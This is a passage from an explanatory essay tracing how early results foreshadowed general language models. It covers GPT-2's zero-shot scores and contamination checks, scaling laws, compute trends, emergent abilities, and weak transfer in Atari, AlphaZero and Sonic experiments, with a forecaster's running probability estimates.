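That collection contained no answers, but choosing text to resemble a test makes the score a weaker sign of generality, so the 61.5 percent is the better number for a forecaster to use. Trinh and Le also compared groups of ten networks, and a group trained on varied sources did better than one trained only on the specially chosen pages. Breadth of text therefore seemed to help more than similarity to the test, which was encouraging for anyone who hoped to train one model for everything.

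Critics doubted that the score had anything to do with common sense. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, argued that the method had three serious flaws and that no approach based on data alone could be a serious model of such reasoning. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked whether the scores were evidence of common sense. In one of the questions, a drain is clogged with hair and the program must decide what "it" means in "it has to be cleaned". A program could choose "drain" merely because words for drains and cleaning often appear together.

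They proposed two checks, which *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) describes and adopts. The first is to score questions with such associations separately. The second is to swap the two candidates' names in the 131 questions that allow it. If Paul tries to call George and "he" isn't available, then "he" is George, and after the swap "he" should be Paul. A program that understands the sentence gets both versions right. These were sensible objections to a score of 63.7, though language models later beat the test, as the title of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) suggests.

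### GPT-1 before fine-tuning

The GPT-1 paper appeared in the same month as Trinh and Le's. Its fine-tuned scores got most of the attention, but Radford and colleagues had also tested the network before fine-tuning, when it could only continue text. To classify a film review, they added "very" to the end and compared the probabilities of two next words, "positive" and "negative". After "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. very", a model might give "negative" a probability of 0.0005 and "positive" 0.0002. Both are tiny because hardly any text continues this way, but the method uses only which is larger, so it would classify this review as negative.

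According to OpenAI, this method classified about 80 percent of sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 91.3 percent after fine-tuning. The email company could have used it to sort its messages without labels, but a spam filter that is wrong about one message in five would be of little use.

The team devised similar tests for three other tasks. They judged a sentence grammatical if its average probability per word was above a cut-off. For reading exams they chose the most probable answer, and for ambiguous pronouns they compared the two candidates much as Trinh and Le did. They repeated all four tests at intervals during pretraining, and the scores rose steadily as the network got better at predicting text. Networks with random weights did no better than chance, so the scoring methods alone did not produce the results.

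The rise mattered more than the scores, which were often poor. On reading exams the network still did worse than a simple baseline that slides a window along the passage. The network was trained only to predict the next word piece in novels. If that alone improved its grammar, its judgement of film reviews and its exam answers at the same time, then anything that improved prediction might improve them further. OpenAI pointed out that it had used only about 5 GB of text and a single machine with eight graphics cards, so there was plenty of room to increase both.

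### Why web pages might teach tasks

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, gave a reason to expect this. A program built for one task learns the probability of an output given an input, or p(output | input). A general system also has to know which task to do, because the same article might need a summary or a translation:

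p(output | input, task)

A task's instruction, input and output can all go in one piece of text, such as "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French version. Another team had already trained one model on ten labelled tasks in a similar format. Radford and colleagues observed that the web is full of such examples, written for other reasons. In one page from their collection, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says it sounds somewhat better in French and then gives the French word, which a model can predict only by translating.

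Training on labelled translations reduces a model's error on the French words, while training a language model on the same text reduces its error on every word, including the French ones. A model that predicted all of the text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. Real training stops far short of that point, and in the team's early experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labels. The team speculated that a large enough model would start to learn tasks from ordinary pages. They also cited as inspiration a 2018 finding that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had learned to translate names between languages.

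The GPT-2 team wanted training text that demonstrated as many kinds of task as possible, so they collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping links that had earned at least three points from other users. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They left out Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. Radford's team of 2017 had trained and tested on reviews, and Trinh and Le had searched for pages that resembled their test. The GPT-2 team deliberately avoided assuming which tasks would come up. This rules out one easy explanation of the results as narrow ability, that the training data was chosen to suit the tests.

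### Four sizes of model

The team trained four Transformers on WebText. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the second smallest was the size of the larger BERT. The name GPT-2 originally referred only to the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without fine-tuning on three tests of filling in a missing word.

| Model | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Common noun in a children's book | Name in a children's book |
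|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 46.0 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 93.3 | 89.1 |
| Best earlier system | 59.2 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| People | over 95 | 96 | 92 |

The figures for people come from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. For the children's books, the program chooses among ten words, while on LAMBADA it can give any word.

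GPT-2 first scored 52.7 percent on LAMBADA. The researchers found that most of its wrong answers were reasonable continuations that could not have ended the sentence, so they added a filter that excluded very common words such as "the". This raised the score to a record 63.2 percent. The earlier record-holder also used a restriction, choosing only among words in the passage, so the comparison is not especially unfair, but about 10 points of GPT-2's score came from a filter designed by people who had studied the test.

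The gains from size were also shrinking on LAMBADA. For each doubling of the parameters, accuracy rose by about 6 points between the smallest model and the second, 4 points between the second and the third, and 3 points between the third and the largest.

### Strong and weak results together

The other tasks were less like predicting the next word. The last column gives the best system the paper reports apart from GPT-2.

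| Task | GPT-2 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd), percent correct | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 score | 55 | just under 89 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5 |
| Summaries of news articles, average ROUGE | 21.4 | 32.8 |
| Factual questions, percent correct | 4.1 | 30 to 50 |

GPT-2 beat earlier systems only on the pronoun test, where people score above 92 percent. Radford and colleagues, who built GPT-2, recommended reading Trichelair's paper alongside this result because the test is so small.

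In CoQA, a person asks a series of questions about a passage, and some questions, such as "Why?", make sense only after the earlier ones. The team gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and "A:", and took the text it produced next as its answer. People score about 89 on the test, and a system based on BERT came close. But GPT-2 did at least as well as three of the four original systems for the test, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. Some of its success came from crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

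The factual questions were ones people had typed into a search engine. The systems in the last column could search documents for the answer, while GPT-2 had only its weights. It named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* and California as the largest US state by land area. It was right 63 percent of the time on the 1 percent of questions where it gave its answers the highest probability, so the probabilities helped show what the model had learned. The smallest model did no better than the 1 percent scored by a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question ("who", "what" or "where"). The questions were also hard. Radford answered 14 out of 100 correctly, or 17 by his own more generous count.

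For translation and factual questions, the prompt began with a few worked examples. The team called this zero-shot, but it would count as few-shot under the GPT-3 paper's definitions.

### Why the translation score mattered

GPT-2's BLEU score of 11.5 for translating French into English was bad. The best system that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary.

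OpenAI had tried to remove every non-English page from WebText, GPT-2's training data. When the translation results surprised the team, they searched WebText with a language-detection program and found about 10 MB of French in the 40 GB. Earlier systems that learned to translate without example translations had typically used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2 still beat several of them when translating from French into English, where it could use its much better command of English.

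GPT-2 learned some French, although French was useful in only a tiny fraction of its training text, WebText. This is hard to explain unless training on broad text teaches a model skills that nobody chose. It was the first good evidence that a network would learn rare patterns as well as common ones, which the sentiment neuron could not show.

### Why the summaries mattered

The researchers had GPT-2 summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one and keeping the first three sentences it produced. People online write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a short version of a long post. On ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, GPT-2 averaged 21.4. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's output read like a summary but got details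 wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points to 15.0. The articles and the weights were the same, so the difference came from the hint. Part of the reason must be that without the hint the model just continues the story, and the next events in a story make a poor summary of it. The result matters because a few characters of ordinary text switched the model from continuing an article to restating it, although nobody had trained it to treat those characters as an instruction. Google's translation network had also taken its task from a marker in the input, but engineers had put that marker in every training example, whereas GPT-2 had learned its hint from the way people write.

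### Had GPT-2 memorized the answers?

The most serious objection was that WebText overlapped with the tests. The team recorded every run of eight words in WebText and looked for the same runs in the tests. In standard tests of next-word prediction, an average of 3.2 percent of their eight-word runs also appeared in WebText. An average of 5.9 percent appeared in the tests' own training sets, so WebText gave GPT-2 no unusual advantage on these tests.

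Only 10 of the Winograd items shared any run of eight words with WebText. Two of those were false matches, and only one appeared in a context that revealed the answer. That item could account for less than 1 point of a 7-point improvement. Excluding every LAMBADA passage that had any overlap with WebText lowered the score from 63.2 to 62.9.

CoQA had the most overlap with WebText, which contained about 15 percent of the test's news passages. GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those passages, which added at most 1 point to its overall score of 55. WebText could not have contained CoQA's questions and answers, because the test came out later than any page in the collection.

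GPT-2 memorized some of its training text. Given the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText, it reproduced the rest. But in general it predicted unseen WebText pages about as well as the ones it had trained on, and performance on the two sets improved together as the models grew. A model that relied mainly on memory would have done much better on the pages it had seen.

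The team acknowledged that searching for exact runs of words misses paraphrases, and its analysis gave no figures for translation or summaries. OpenAI also kept WebText private, so outsiders could not check the counts. But overlap would have to be many times larger than the team measured to explain the results on pronouns or CoQA.

### What a reader had in February 2019

Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was far from usable in practice, and that on many tasks it was undoubtedly no better than random. On translation and factual questions, only the larger models beat trivial methods. But scores on reading, translation, summaries and factual questions generally rose with model size, and OpenAI expected more computing power and data to raise them further.

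OpenAI chose which tests to report, and outsiders could not at first try the larger models on other tests because OpenAI had released only the smallest, out of concern about misuse. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) later tested all four sizes on six other tasks, such as deciding which of three ages is the oldest or whether a 41-year-old is older than a 42-year-old. It found no clear improvement with size, and on three of the tasks the models stayed close to chance. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and rewording a question could change the score by several points. Still, the results show that a different choice of tests in 2019 could have shown much less improvement with size.

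Our forecaster's estimate was 45 percent after BERT. The zero-shot results before GPT-2 would each have changed it only a little, and GPT-2 repeated most of what they had shown, so she could reasonably treat them all as one piece of evidence. If nothing like GPT-3 was coming by 2020, she would have expected a model trained only to predict web pages to fail at most of these tasks, or to get no better at them as it grew. She might have put the chance of the results at 70 percent if a system like GPT-3 was coming by then and 35 percent if it wasn't, which would raise her estimate to about 62 percent. Without the overlap analysis, she might have thought the results 60 percent likely even if no such system was coming, which would raise her estimate only to about 49 percent.

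Many of the scores were low. Most of these rose with the size of the model, but it was unclear how long they would keep rising. At 3 points per doubling in size, a model would have to be more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2 to match people on LAMBADA, and the gain per doubling had been falling.

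## Error that fell predictably with data, size and computing power

More than a year before GPT-2, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu found that a simpler measure, a network's error on the task it trains for, followed a steadier trend than GPT-2's test scores would. The team fitted a formula to this error for several kinds of network, which word2vec's makers had not done for their accuracy scores.

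### The curves of 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error follows a power law in the amount of training data:

error = *a* × (data)^*b*

The number *a* sets the height of the curve. The exponent *b* is negative and sets how steeply the curve falls. If *b* is −0.07, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^−0.07, so about 85 percent of it remains. Another tenfold increase leaves 85 percent of that, or 72 percent of the original error. Halving the error would take about 20,000 times as much data.

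The team cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the network size that performed best on data not used in training. The experiments used roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics cards. The last two columns of the table below follow from the exponents.

| Field | Exponent *b* | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
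|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that predict words | −0.066 | 86% | 36,000 times |
| Language models that predict characters | −0.094 | 81% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Naming the object in a photograph | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |

The rows measure different things, so language models may not be the least promising field here, even though they look like it. In translation, speech and images, the error is the share of wrong answers. For a language model, it is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. An error of 3.37 is equivalent to choosing among 29 equally likely words. Halving it would leave a choice among about five, which is a much bigger improvement than "half the error" suggests.

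The power law covers only the middle of the curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, this happened with fewer than about 25 pictures per category. With enough data, the error should level off, because some labels are wrong and the next word isn't always predictable. Hestness and colleagues did not reach this floor in any of the real tasks. Small networks did level off early, because they ran out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

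Better designs lowered the error curve but hardly changed its slope. Two quite different recurrent networks had nearly the same exponent for predicting words. For predicting characters, a better training algorithm cut the error by about 5 percent at every amount of data, as much as using 1.7 times the data would have. Forecasters could therefore extend the curve without guessing what researchers would invent next. But nobody could explain the slopes. Most theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, far steeper than the measured ones.

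### Hundreds of millions of photographs

Two other teams tested whether far more data would also improve transfer. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained networks on 300 million pictures that Google had labelled automatically, with about a fifth of the labels wrong, and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. On COCO, an object-detection test, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet pretraining to 37.4 with pretraining on both ImageNet and Google's pictures. The extra pictures raised the score of a 152-layer network by about 3 points and that of a smaller, 50-layer network by less than 2.

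More than a tenth of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures had near-duplicates in the Google collection. Removing the duplicates made no significant difference to the results, which rules out the most obvious narrow explanation, that the model did well because it had already seen the test pictures.

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using people's hashtags as labels. Their best network correctly named 85.4 percent of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 79.8 percent for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Neither team paid people to label its pictures individually, so image pretraining no longer needed a project like ImageNet.

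Both teams described the gains as logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining error. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range, but the logarithmic rule must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Mahajan and colleagues saw the gains shrink between 1 billion and 3.5 billion photographs, even on tests where accuracy was well below 100 percent. They also got better results when the hashtags matched the test categories.

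### How fast computing power was growing

A power law gives the error for a certain amount of data, but no date. For that, a forecaster needed to know how quickly people were scaling up. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the computation behind well-known results since 2012. They counted the additions and multiplications in each training run or, where a paper gave too little detail, worked from the number of chips and the days of training. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.)

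"AI and Compute" found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from spending more money to use more chips at once.

Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI also thought that cost would eventually limit the trend, but considered it a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

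The post first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, and later corrected it. The larger problem was that the trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, an unusually expensive project. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing power used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. From 2012 to early 2022, the doubling time was closer to 5.7 months.

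### What a reader could work out in 2018

Someone who had read both the Baidu paper and the OpenAI post could have combined them. For word-predicting models, the best size of network grew roughly as data^0.69. Computation depends on the amount of data times the size of the network, so it grows as data^1.69. Ten times the computation therefore pays for 3.9 times the data and a network 2.6 times as large. The error left after a year of tenfold growth would be

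3.9^−0.066 = 0.91

or 91 percent. The same calculation for naming objects in photographs gives 64 percent. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the language model's error would fall by 5 or 6 percent a year instead of 9.

At the faster rate, two years would reduce a language model's error from 3.37 to about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 17 equally likely words instead of 29. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) made a similar projection that September in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, but worked backwards from a target. They calculated that a model would need 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, to get from 3.37 to 2.48, which is near the lowest error estimated to be possible for English. One pass through the text would take 84 years on a single chip, or about a week on 2,048 chips with some changes to the design. GPT-3, which came eight months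 later, was seven times as large as the model in their projection.

These calculations did not show what a model with an error of 2.48 could do. Choosing among 12 words instead of 29 is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the model can translate or answer a question. The only evidence linking lower error to such abilities was that scores without fine-tuning had mostly risen as GPT-1 trained and as GPT-2 grew.

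Our forecaster's estimate of 62 percent after GPT-2 left out these curves, although most of them were already public. They should have raised it a little, because the curves and the growth in computing together made it more likely that somebody would soon pay for a much larger model. The increase should be small because error could fall smoothly for years without producing anything like GPT-3. For example, she might put the chance of seeing such curves at 80 percent if a system like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and 65 percent if it wasn't, which would raise her estimate to about 67 percent.

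### Kaplan's curves for language models

The Baidu team had mainly varied the data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) fitted error to the size of the data and the size of the model together, for both images and text. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI for Transformers and added computing power. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training text from 22 million word pieces to 23 billion. They found three power laws:

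error = (88 trillion ÷ parameters)^0.076

error = (54 trillion ÷ word pieces of training text)^0.095

error = (310 million ÷ petaflop/s-days of computing)^0.050

Each formula holds only when nothing else is in short supply. The first, for example, assumes plenty of text and long enough training. Doubling the parameters reduces the error to 95 percent of its previous value, and using ten times the computing power reduces it to 89 percent, close to the 91 percent a reader could have worked out in 2018. The shape of the network made little difference. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the error.

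The finding most relevant to generality was that as the models got better at predicting web pages, which they were trained on, they also got better at predicting other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. Their error on those texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with their error on web pages.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended making the model about five times as large for each tenfold increase in computing power, while using only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues refined the proportions in 2022. Their version gave more of the computing budget to data.

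A reader who knew GPT-3's size in advance could have forecast its error. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word piece, so training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion word pieces takes about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of computing. The third formula then gives an error of about 1.8, equivalent to choosing among six equally likely word pieces, and GPT-3's actual error was close to the curve. For a model of GPT-2's size, the first formula gives 2.3, equivalent to choosing among ten.

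The curves also could not continue indefinitely. Extended far enough, the formula for computing power gives a lower error than the formula for data allows, so at least one of them has to fail. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two would conflict at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but said that point could be ten times higher or lower. That estimate left room for a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, if someone would pay to train it.

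"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that researchers still had to find out whether lower error would improve performance on real tasks. It also said that smooth curves might hide changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

The forecaster could reasonably have judged these results 75 percent likely if a system like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and 50 percent likely if it wasn't. That would raise her forecast of such a system from 67 to 75 percent. The paper came from the organization that had built GPT-2 and gave it a reason to build something much larger.

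Similar curves also led to a pessimistic forecast. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), published two months after GPT-3, calculated that cutting the error on ImageNet to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion, even on the more favourable of two curves. It concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets on current trends without fundamental changes in design. When a power law has a shallow slope, any fixed target is expensive to reach. GPT-3 became useful for many tasks without reaching such a target, because a modest fall in prediction error came with abilities that the curve did not describe.

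### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a model's overall error is predictable but its particular abilities are not. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8 percent in the second-largest GPT-3 model to 80 percent in the largest. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25 percent, every version of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. The team compared this to the weather, where one day's temperature is harder to forecast than a season's average.

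In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes. Suppose an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right 30 percent of the time gets the whole answer right less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴). At 53 percent per digit the score is 8 percent, and at 95 percent per digit it is 81 percent. The chance of getting a digit right rises fairly steadily, but the score looks like GPT-3's sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced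 all-or-nothing scores with smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared, though they allowed that some might be real.

Some jumps remain even when the scoring can show gradual improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance stayed flat until the model's prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that models of the same size can fall into two separate groups, depending only on the random numbers that training starts from. The average over many such models would rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

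The scoring objection offers some hope for forecasting. If the probability of getting each digit right rises steadily, somebody could have measured it in small models and predicted three-digit addition. But they would have needed to think of testing addition, and the error curve doesn't show which abilities to test. People who use a model for sums need the whole answer to be right, so for them the jump is real whatever its cause.

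### What drives progress now

Prediction error is still much easier to forecast than performance on tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted average performance over many tasks, but left predicting individual tasks to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

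*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result. Models with the same prediction error tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they learned from the same data. This supports the link that was missing in 2018, but only for a fixed collection of text. The reason for the power law itself was still unclear in October 2025, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*

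Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch considers scale the main cause of progress, though this has not always seemed obvious. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead, followed by a disappointing reception for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

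By then, companies had another way to use computing power. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and they learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Kaplan's curves describe pretraining, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would have missed much of this gain.

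The supply of chips may slow the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers produce more.

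## Results of the same years that misled

Word vectors, the sentiment neuron and GPT-2 stand out now because language models succeeded. In the same years, programs learned one video game after another, and a single network did eight tasks at once. Some of these results looked more like generality than anything in language research did. Other studies found that a tiny change to a question or a picture made a highly rated system fail, which could make the whole approach look hopeless.

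For each promising result, an observer had to work out whether the training algorithm, the network's design, or the trained network itself, with its one set of weights, was general. A teaching method may work for both chess and the violin, but its chess pupils still can't play the violin. In the same way, a training algorithm may work for many tasks without producing a network that can do them all. General ability requires a single trained network that can do different tasks.

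### Atari games, one network at a time

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, gave the program only the picture on the screen, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible moves. The network, called DQN, looks at the last four frames and estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. Training corrects each estimate with the help of the next one:

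target for a move = points gained at once + γ × highest estimate on the next screen

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later points count for less. For example, a move in Breakout might score nothing immediately but put the paddle in place to return the ball. If the network's highest estimate on the next screen is 2 points and γ is 0.99, the target is 1.98. If the network estimated the move at 1.5, training raises that estimate toward 1.98. Over 10 million frames, credit for a point spreads back to the moves that made it possible.

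DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. A 2015 follow-up in *Nature* covered many more games and had "human-level control" in its title. Its scoring scale set random play at 0 and a professional games tester at 100, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

Mnih and colleagues used the same algorithm, design and settings for every game, so their method was general, but each trained network learned only one game. A hurried reader could easily have pictured one network playing all seven, because the 2013 paper described its goal as "a single neural network agent" that could learn as many games as possible. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, pointed out that even Pong and Breakout had separate networks, though both games consist of hitting a moving ball with a paddle.

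They then trained one network to imitate eight DQN experts, each trained on a different game. It reached at least 85 percent of the expert's best score on five games, about 63 percent on two and 24 percent on the last. The network had several skills, but somebody had to train an expert for each one first. Starting from such a network could also speed up learning on a new game. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) reviewed work of this kind and described the gains on Atari as typically fairly small.

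A more revealing test was whether a network could play a slightly different version of the game it was trained on. Many Atari cartridges came with variations designed for human players. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained networks on the standard versions of four games and tested them on nine variations without further training. The table gives the average scores on five of the variations.

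| Variation | Network trained on the standard version | Network trained from scratch on the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with vehicles that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout, with hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, with moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, with hidden aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 |

The networks trained on the standard version did worse on eight of the nine variations, and on the ninth both kinds scored almost nothing. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the rule "go up and avoid the cars" works in every version, but the networks had apparently learned something else. Standard methods against overfitting did make their features more useful as a starting point for further training. *Schema Networks* had reported a similar weakness a year earlier, in 2017, in a different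 learning program that trained on ordinary Breakout and then struggled when the researchers rearranged the game.

A 2015 paper also gave reason to doubt how much DQN's learned features mattered. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues identified the main assumptions built into DQN's design and put them into simple linear features. If a shallow method could do as well as the title suggests, some of DQN's success came from assumptions that suit Atari screens.

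Our forecaster's estimate after the word vectors was 14 percent. Believing that one network had learned all seven games, she might have judged the Atari result three times as likely if something like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 as if it wasn't, which would have raised her estimate to 33 percent. Once she knew that each network played one game, a ratio of 1.1 would have been more reasonable. That ratio raises her estimate only to 15 percent, so she could leave the change out of her running estimate.

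### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's next famous result, had the same limitation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and gives a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. The program uses these to search promising continuations before it picks a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the final result and the moves that the search preferred, which improve on the network's first guesses.

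AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though it trained on thousands of Google's specialized chips. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the champion shogi program 90 to 8, with two draws, and beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go 60 to 40. Stockfish relied on evaluation and search methods that people had refined for decades, and it examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000.

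AlphaZero's results were strong evidence for a general algorithm. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so we cannot tell from the results whether knowing chess helps with shogi. The algorithm also needs exact rules to look ahead and a clear result at the end of every game, neither of which is available when the task is summarizing an article. A forecaster could have expected AlphaZero to succeed whether or not general systems were close, since DeepMind had already done the same for Go.

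### Universe

In *Universe* (2016), its December announcement of a new software platform, OpenAI wrote that the field was still building narrow systems, partly because programs did not carry their experience from one task to the next. Universe let a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's goal was a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

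The first release had about a thousand environments, and MIT Technology Review covered it under the headline *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that environments and computing power were replacing fixed datasets as the focus of competition in the field.

The results were much more modest. One agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and beat human players' scores. Others learned racing games. In some browser tasks, agents could not find the reward by trial and error and had to imitate recordings of people. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a measure of success, which reinforcement learning needs. OpenAI reported no transfer from one environment to another, and promised to release a transfer benchmark within weeks.

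When Universe launched, only its interface was general. A forecaster could treat Universe as a sign of OpenAI's goals, but the existence of a platform for testing generality is not evidence that any system will pass the test. OpenAI later replaced Universe with Retro, another library of games.

In April 2018, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI used Retro to measure transfer. They took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and kept 11 for testing. Most of the objects and textures in the test levels also appeared in the training levels, but in different layouts. A program could practise on each test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play. It earned 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

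| Player | Average score over the practice period |
|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm, from scratch | 1,489 |
| PPO, after training on the other levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, from scratch | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, after training on the other levels | 2,969 |
| A simple script that never looks at the screen | 1,904 |
| People | 7,438 |

"Gotta Learn Fast" (2018) tested whether training on some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games helped learning programs play other levels. The earlier training doubled PPO's score but barely helped Rainbow. Human players, who had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, scored more than twice as high as the best program. A forecaster who saw so little transfer between Sonic levels had no reason to expect much transfer from games to office work.

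### One network for eight tasks

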